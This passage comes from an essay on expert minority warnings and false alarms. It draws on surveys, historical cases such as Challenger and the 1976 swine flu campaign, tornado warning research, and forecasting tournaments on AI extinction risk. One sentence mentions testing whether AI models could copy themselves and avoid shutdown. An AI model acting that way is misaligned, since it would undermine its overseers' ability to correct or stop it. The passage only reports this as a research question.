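How much attention people pay to a split among experts may also depend on why they think it exists. Beebe and colleagues, whose survey found that non-experts overestimate disagreement among climate scientists, also asked some participants to rate possible causes of disagreement from 0 (not important) to 4 (very important). Non-experts (students in Dublin and former students of the University at Buffalo) and climate scientists rated the causes for climate science, and physicists who study cosmic rays rated the same causes for their own field.

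| Cause of disagreement | Climate scientists | Students | Former students | Cosmic-ray physicists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Financial incentives | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Some of those involved are less well informed | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Uncertain data | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Non-experts and climate scientists rated uncertain data as an equally important reason for expert disagreement, but non-experts more often suspected the experts of politics, greed or ignorance. Some of that suspicion makes sense. Many of the climate "experts" the public sees are commentators with an agenda, and climate scientists themselves rated ideology as a much more important factor in their field than physicists did in theirs.

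Beebe and colleagues interpreted the non-experts' answers as a serious lack of trust in scientists, but answers to the survey's direct question about trust suggest otherwise. A different group of students and former students, who answered a second questionnaire, rated their trust in climate science experts at about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 3, barely below their trust in other scientists. People apparently can trust a profession and still suspect the motives of members who argue in public. A warning from a minority is especially likely to raise this suspicion because it usually starts the argument. Many people who saw Hubinger's reply to Coxon as fear marketing were attributing a disagreement to money, as Beebe's respondents did.

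The second questionnaire also asked whether meeting equally well-informed people with a different opinion on climate change made respondents less confident in their own. Students and former students tended to say no, which fits Cameron's finding that people return to their earlier view when faced with conflict. They were also more likely than climate scientists to think that two well-informed experts could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data.

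Climate scientists tended to agree that publicising the extent of their disagreements reduces public trust, which gives them a reason to choose their words carefully. American climate experts reported less disagreement in their field than their foreign colleagues did. Beebe and colleagues suggest that the Americans may feel pressure to play it down in case opponents exploit it. They also suggest a more innocent explanation, that the Americans were thinking of the basic question of whether the planet is warming, which is politically contested in their country. If experts do feel such pressure, outsiders who hear that "scientists agree" may be hearing a summary that understates the disagreement.

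### Alarm and neglect

The same public can overreact to one danger and neglect another. In the late 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency compared how Americans and its own experts ranked environmental health risks. According to Sunstein, the public's top five included radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites, neither of which the experts considered a high risk. The public ranked indoor air pollution and indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, lowest, though the experts rated both high.

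Sunstein bases part of his explanation on work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who asked people how 45 imaginary news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nuclear power plant. An accident at a plant in another state would greatly reduce trust, while a year without safety problems would raise it very little. People also found sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Discussing a risk can itself raise concern, even when most of what people hear is trustworthy reassurance that the risk is tiny. A majority of experts may therefore frighten people more by answering a warning at length than by answering it briefly. Indoor radon, by contrast, has no accident, villain or television pictures, and people don't argue about it on the evening news.

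Naming a cause can also increase fear. Sunstein cites research in which people would pay more for flight insurance against losses from "terrorism" than against losses from all causes, which include terrorism. AI researchers made a similar mistake when they gave higher estimates for extinction through loss of control than for extinction by AI in general.

People can hear an admission of ignorance as a warning. In the American survey they reported in 2019, Viscusi and colleagues told people that scientists did not know whether the small doses of drugs in drinking water could cause serious health risks. About 69% said they would pay $50 a year to remove the drugs. An expert who says "we don't know" about a chemical in the tap water may cause more alarm than one who calls a serious danger "unlikely".

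### Headlines about extinction

Shendruk complained that talk of extinction by AI draws attention away from harms such as fraud using faked videos. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with. Similarly, researchers in the University College London survey named misuse and misinformation more often than extinction.

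This is good evidence that worrying about one danger does not leave a person less able to worry about another. It doesn't fully answer Shendruk's complaint, because newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, and an experiment on individual readers cannot measure how either is used. The experiments also don't settle whether the public worries too much about AI. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, members of the public thought a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050 was much less likely than the experts did.

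Word choice could make Hubinger and his critics sound further apart than they are. Numbers the size of Hubinger's "more than 10%" lead people to think about extinction happening, while the word "unlikely" leads them to think about it not happening. But on the IPCC's scale, any probability below 33% is "unlikely". Unless Hubinger meant a third or more, a newspaper could accurately have reported that one of Anthropic's leading safety researchers thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone within a decade.

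## How often warnings prove right, and what errors cost

Readers could judge a warning better if they knew how often such warnings come true. Doctors know how far to trust a positive test because researchers have followed up large numbers of patients, including those whose results were wrong. Nobody has followed up every warning from a minority of experts. The evidence consists of famous stories, one study of alleged false alarms, a forecasting tournament whose first questions have reached their deadlines, and a nearly complete count for tornado warnings.

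### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

A success rate is the number of sound warnings divided by the number of all warnings, and memory distorts both numbers. People remember ridiculous prophets and minorities who were proved right, such as the scientists who argued in 2020 that the coronavirus was airborne, but forget researchers who raised a concern, later found it groundless and dropped it.

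Suppose expert minorities issued 1,000 warnings over a century, and 30 of them, or 3%, were sound. Officials heeded 20 of the 30 and prevented the harm, so ten disasters happened. A historian who divides disasters by warnings would conclude that 1% of the warnings were sound. Someone who reads popular books about the ten disasters and the ten silliest false alarms would conclude that 50% were.

The 20 heeded warnings are hard to judge, because a precaution that works prevents the disaster that would have shown it was needed. If the town empties its reservoir and the dam stands all winter, residents who paid $1 million may decide that the ten engineers were wrong. To find out, they would have to look for direct evidence of the danger, for instance by drilling into the concrete.

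Probabilities are even harder to mark right or wrong. An expert who puts the chance of a disaster at 10% may be well calibrated even if it doesn't happen, and a town that acts on risks of 1% or more would still have been right to act on the warning. A list of successful warnings could never include one of human extinction, because no one would be left to record it.

### Four warnings

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The rubber rings that sealed the rockets' joints stiffened in the cold. No shuttle had flown with its joints below 53 °F (12 °C), and the forecast was for a freezing night. NASA officials objected, and four Thiokol managers overruled the engineers without polling them. Roger Boisjoly, who had argued hardest against the launch, testified that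 nobody in the room spoke in favor of launching, though some colleagues said later they supported the decision. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. This is a rare case in which later events settled such a disagreement, because the shuttles kept flying. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing two or more would have been about 39% if the engineers were right and about one in a million if the managers were.

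Experts can also agree on an alarm that proves false. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one. It resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. Hansen and Tickner write in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the experts President Ford called together voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. One member of an earlier advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread. British researchers who gave the virus to six volunteers saw only minor symptoms in four of them and thought a pandemic very unlikely. The virus did not return that winter. Officials stopped the campaign in December, after vaccinating 40 million people and receiving 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was at least five times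 as common among vaccinated people as among others.

Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, gave even odds of a large earthquake on the New Madrid fault, in the central United States, within about two days of December 3, 1990, because he expected tidal forces to peak then. A panel of seismologists rejected the prediction in October. His one prominent supporter among earthquake specialists was David Stewart of Southeast Missouri State University. Newspapers had reported that Browning predicted the 1989 earthquake near San Francisco, but seismologists who checked his statements found only a general forecast of earthquakes around the world. Schools closed in several states and reporters filled the town of New Madrid, but no large earthquake came.

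The biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s. Ehrlich studied butterflies, but many people shared his fear. He wrote that he had met nobody familiar with the situation who thought India would feed itself by 1971, though it is hard to say now how many agronomists agreed with him. Famines killed millions of people in the 1970s, far fewer than he expected. India's wheat harvest more than doubled between 1965 and 1972 as farmers planted high-yielding varieties. Ehrlich's warning did not bring this about, since India had imported the new seed in bulk in 1966, two years before the book appeared.

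None of these is a clean case of an expert minority. The engineers who understood the shuttle's seals mostly supported the warning, and Ford's advisers were unanimous. Browning was an outsider with an ally, and Ehrlich was writing outside his specialty about a fear that many people shared. The cases are still useful for comparing warnings. Thiokol's engineers named a part, a reason it would fail and a temperature, and asked only for a delay until the weather warmed up. Browning's tidal theory had already failed to convince seismologists. But we make that comparison in hindsight, and collecting more famous cases would not show how often warnings prove right, because people choose those cases for how they ended.

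### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner's chapter, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013, is the most systematic attempt to check alarms that people had called false. The agency's first collection of ignored warnings, in 2001, contained no false alarms. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. So Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation.

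They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later science supported at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose it. To judge the science, they relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, then on journal articles. Their list sorts the cases as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
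|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence not settled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution had risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms were also American. In 1977 the government required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think the mechanism is irrelevant to people. Regulators were slow to let companies irradiate food to kill germs. And in 1971 the Agriculture Department had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a blight to return. The blight did return, but it did much less damage than the year before.

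Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them is misplaced. BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'* went further, stating that early alarms by scientists are rarely false. The 88 cases they reviewed cannot support that claim, because they are not a sample of alarms. Most came from a few books, and each was included because a critic had attacked it. The list omits warnings that everybody accepts as sound, such as the one about smoking, and the thousands of worries that came to nothing without any regulator noticing. Hansen and Tickner measured how often a critic's charge of needless regulation is correct under a strict definition.

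The share of false alarms depends heavily on the definition. Hardly any scientist now believes that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and the scare cut the number of children being vaccinated in Britain, but this list does not count it as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. If all 11 alarms in that row had been false, there would be 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, so false alarms would make up about 35% of the cases in those three rows. That is an upper limit, since the row includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women. Without that row, the share is 12.5%, or four false alarms in 32 cases.

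A danger can also be classed as a "real risk" even if the warning greatly exaggerated it. Acid rain qualifies because it damaged sensitive forests in the eastern United States, mainly spruce and fir at high altitude, although most forests showed no known harm. This distinction matters for low-probability, high-stakes risks because the size of the harm is most of what people dispute.

Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They list Love Canal as a real risk, while Kuran and Sunstein used it as their main example of a fear that went beyond the evidence. *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) first published the results, which the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox then questioned in a comment titled "Regulatory False Positives: True, False, or Uncertain?" The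 word "uncertain" fits the largest row in the table, the 32 of 88 cases that remain unsettled. The fairest reading is that critics of regulation call many things false alarms too early, and that nobody knows how many alarms are false.

### What two kinds of expert predicted in 2022

A forecasting tournament avoids selective memory because the organisers record every forecast in advance. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters (people with proven records of predicting events up to about two years ahead) estimate the chances of various disasters. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, again defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 9%. For human extinction, defined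 as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the medians were 6% for specialists and 1% for superforecasters.

The groups were furthest apart on AI. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the superforecasters put it at about 2%. Yet they largely agreed about what to do next. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that when each group divided an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both gave AI the largest share.

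The specialists were not representative of their fields. According to the institute's full report, about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader pointed out that 51% of the specialists dropped out, while 19% of the superforecasters did. Participants on both sides were probably unusual in being willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world.

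Participants discussed the questions in teams for four months, and the organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as good forecasts, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people were methodically weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, on questions where no result would embarrass them for decades. Those most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were. One participant recalled engaging less than intended, partly because feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details.

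The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week exchange in April and May 2023 among 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. They read, held online discussions and met by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining disagreement.

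Both the worried participants and the sceptics thought it about 90% likely that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a collapse in population or well-being, the worried group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about when the harm would come.

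The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group reasoned from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct. Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift these views. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar body would find models able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

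### How the forecasts have held up

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that events had settled by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
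| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Over all the settled questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too hopeful about climate technology, the specialists more so. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

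Individually, neither kind of forecaster beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The rule's success on those questions is a poor reason to trust it to predict whether a dam will burst, since it would score well every winter until the dam burst.

The AI results should shift an outsider's trust toward the specialists by about 3 to 1 on the question of how fast AI will advance. Multiplying the specialists' advantages on the four questions in the table gives about 65 to 1, but that treats the questions as independent, when a single belief about the speed of AI lay behind all four.

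Superforecasters and specialists disagree about extinction only partly because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.225%, and specialists put it at 2%. When they supposed that AI able to do all human work would exist by 2070, superforecasters raised their figure to 1% and specialists raised theirs to 6%. Correcting the superforecasters' error about speed would therefore raise their figure more than fourfold, but the specialists' figure would still be six times as high.

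The institute found no link between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about long-run risk. A link would have been hard to find, because the participants most and least worried about AI had broadly agreed on 45 shorter-run questions. If a worried forecaster and an unworried one both give an event a 60% chance, they score the same whatever happens. Near-term questions can expose people who misunderstand the present and test a chain of reasoning whose early steps are expected soon, but they provide little evidence about a step that nobody expects before 2045.

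A more recent comparison gives a similar result on the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had predicted much too little progress, AI experts somewhat too little, and company leaders slightly too much. This is a reason to take insiders such as Coxon and Hubinger seriously about what AI will soon be able to do, though whether it will kill anyone is a separate question.

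Faster progress in AI has not obviously made specialists more afraid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts currently estimate the risk of an AI-linked catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave 0.35% and 5%. The panels contain different people, so the lower 2050 estimate may reflect who answered. Shendruk thinks rerunning the tournament would produce only "a fresher hunch".

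The same limit applies to AI forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers do not yet know how this skill declines on other kinds.

### Crying wolf

Tornadoes are one of the few dangers for which someone counts how often warnings prove right. *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, cites a false alarm rate of 75% for American tornado warnings. Few people would want the sirens switched off even so, because sheltering takes minutes and a tornado can kill.

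False alarms may lead people to ignore later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, allowing for other differences, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share (a typical difference between areas) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

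Forecasters can reduce false alarms by demanding more evidence before they warn, but they then miss more storms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that American forecasters had raised their threshold for a warning without becoming more skilful, and that residents had less time to take cover. Simmons still saw merit in the change. His 2009 results suggested that the effects of fewer false alarms and more missed storms roughly offset each other, so neither a looser nor a stricter threshold would clearly save lives.

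Survey results are more mixed. Some researchers have found that people respond less in counties with many false alarms, even though residents know little about their county's rate. The surveys in the Southeast found no such effect. Experiments have found a moderate effect. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, one group received 45 recommendations to salt, 29 of them false alarms, and another received 56, 38 of them false alarms. The second group trusted the forecasts less and followed the advice less often.

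The more cautious advice also caught 18 freezes instead of 16, so students who ignored it gave up slightly more protection. Cutting false alarms a little below the usual rate helped little, but giving the probability of a freeze improved both the students' decisions and their willingness to follow advice. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from a game in which players decided whether to take a protective action. Flat recommendations became less persuasive after false alarms because they had sounded certain. Forecasts with probabilities remained more persuasive, and explaining how the advice was worked out without giving the figures did not have the same effect.

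This matters for anyone who warns about a danger they think unlikely. If Hubinger says "more than 10%" and the decade passes safely, his estimate will have held up reasonably well. But people who heard only that an Anthropic researcher expected AI to kill everyone will think he raised a false alarm.

Carnation, a small town in Washington state, lies below a dam, and its evacuation alarm has repeatedly sounded for no reason. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the mayor driving up to the evacuation site each time and finding nobody else there. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about such errors, because openness can limit the loss of trust.

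The imaginary town can include this effect in its calculation, where emptying the reservoir costs $1 million and a burst costs $100 million. Suppose each needless emptying raises the chance that the council refuses each of its next ten warnings by one percentage point, and one in ten of those warnings is sound. Refusing a warning then costs the town $9 million on average ($10 million of expected damage, less the $1 million saved by not emptying the reservoir). Each needless emptying therefore costs an extra $0.9 million in lost trust, which raises the threshold for acting from 1% to just under 2%. Lost trust is a good reason to be more careful about marginal warnings, but on these assumptions the ten engineers' pooled estimate of 5.1% is still well above the threshold.

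### What each error costs

Ford's advisers may have been sensible to recommend swine flu vaccination even though the epidemic never came. The government set aside $135 million for the vaccine. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $7 billion and $3.9 billion. Dividing the vaccine's cost by those economic losses shows that vaccination was worth the money if the chance of a pandemic was above 2% to 3.5%, assuming it would have prevented all the damage. The campaign's final cost was probably nearer $225 million, because the government also faced more than 4,100 lawsuits. Even then the threshold is below 6%, or below 12% if the vaccine had prevented only half the damage. Several theories of flu then pointed to an epidemic, so a well-informed adviser could easily have put the chance above that.

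The weak point was the choice of precaution. Storing the vaccine would have cost much of the same money and avoided the injuries, unless the disease came back. Officials thought distributing stored vaccine would take too long, but the committee never properly discussed storage at its meeting. Hansen and Tickner conclude that decision-makers should hear dissent before they act, which is useful whether the dissenters are raising the alarm or doubting it.

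They also argue that false alarms do less harm than missed warnings because regulators soon discover the mistake and few people are harmed. That was true of swine flu, which was over within a year, but less true of the others. The American government withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and allowed no new uses of irradiation for some 15 years, and saccharin kept its warning label until 2000. Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms also bring benefits. The saccharin scare encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners, and the flu campaign led to a national system for tracking disease. These are real gains, but a government can pay for disease tracking without vaccinating 40 million people.

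When a precaution is easy to take, ignoring a correct warning still tends to do more harm than heeding a false one. Thiokol's engineers wanted NASA to wait for warmer weather, and launching put at risk seven lives and a spacecraft worth well over a billion dollars. Even a one-in-100 risk of seal failure, on top of the usual danger, would have justified the delay.

Some precautions do serious harm that cannot be undone. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have backed a proposal to sterilise every Indian man with three or more children. India already had its own population control programme, and he did not cause what followed. But during the state of emergency from 1975 to 1977, officials who shared his fear sterilised about eight million people in a single year, many of them under pressure. The famine that was supposed to justify such measures never came.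 A town that lowers its reservoir because ten engineers wrongly fear a crack can refill it in spring. A precaution that permanently harms people who never agreed to it should require a much higher probability of disaster, and much better evidence for it, than a temporary one that costs money.
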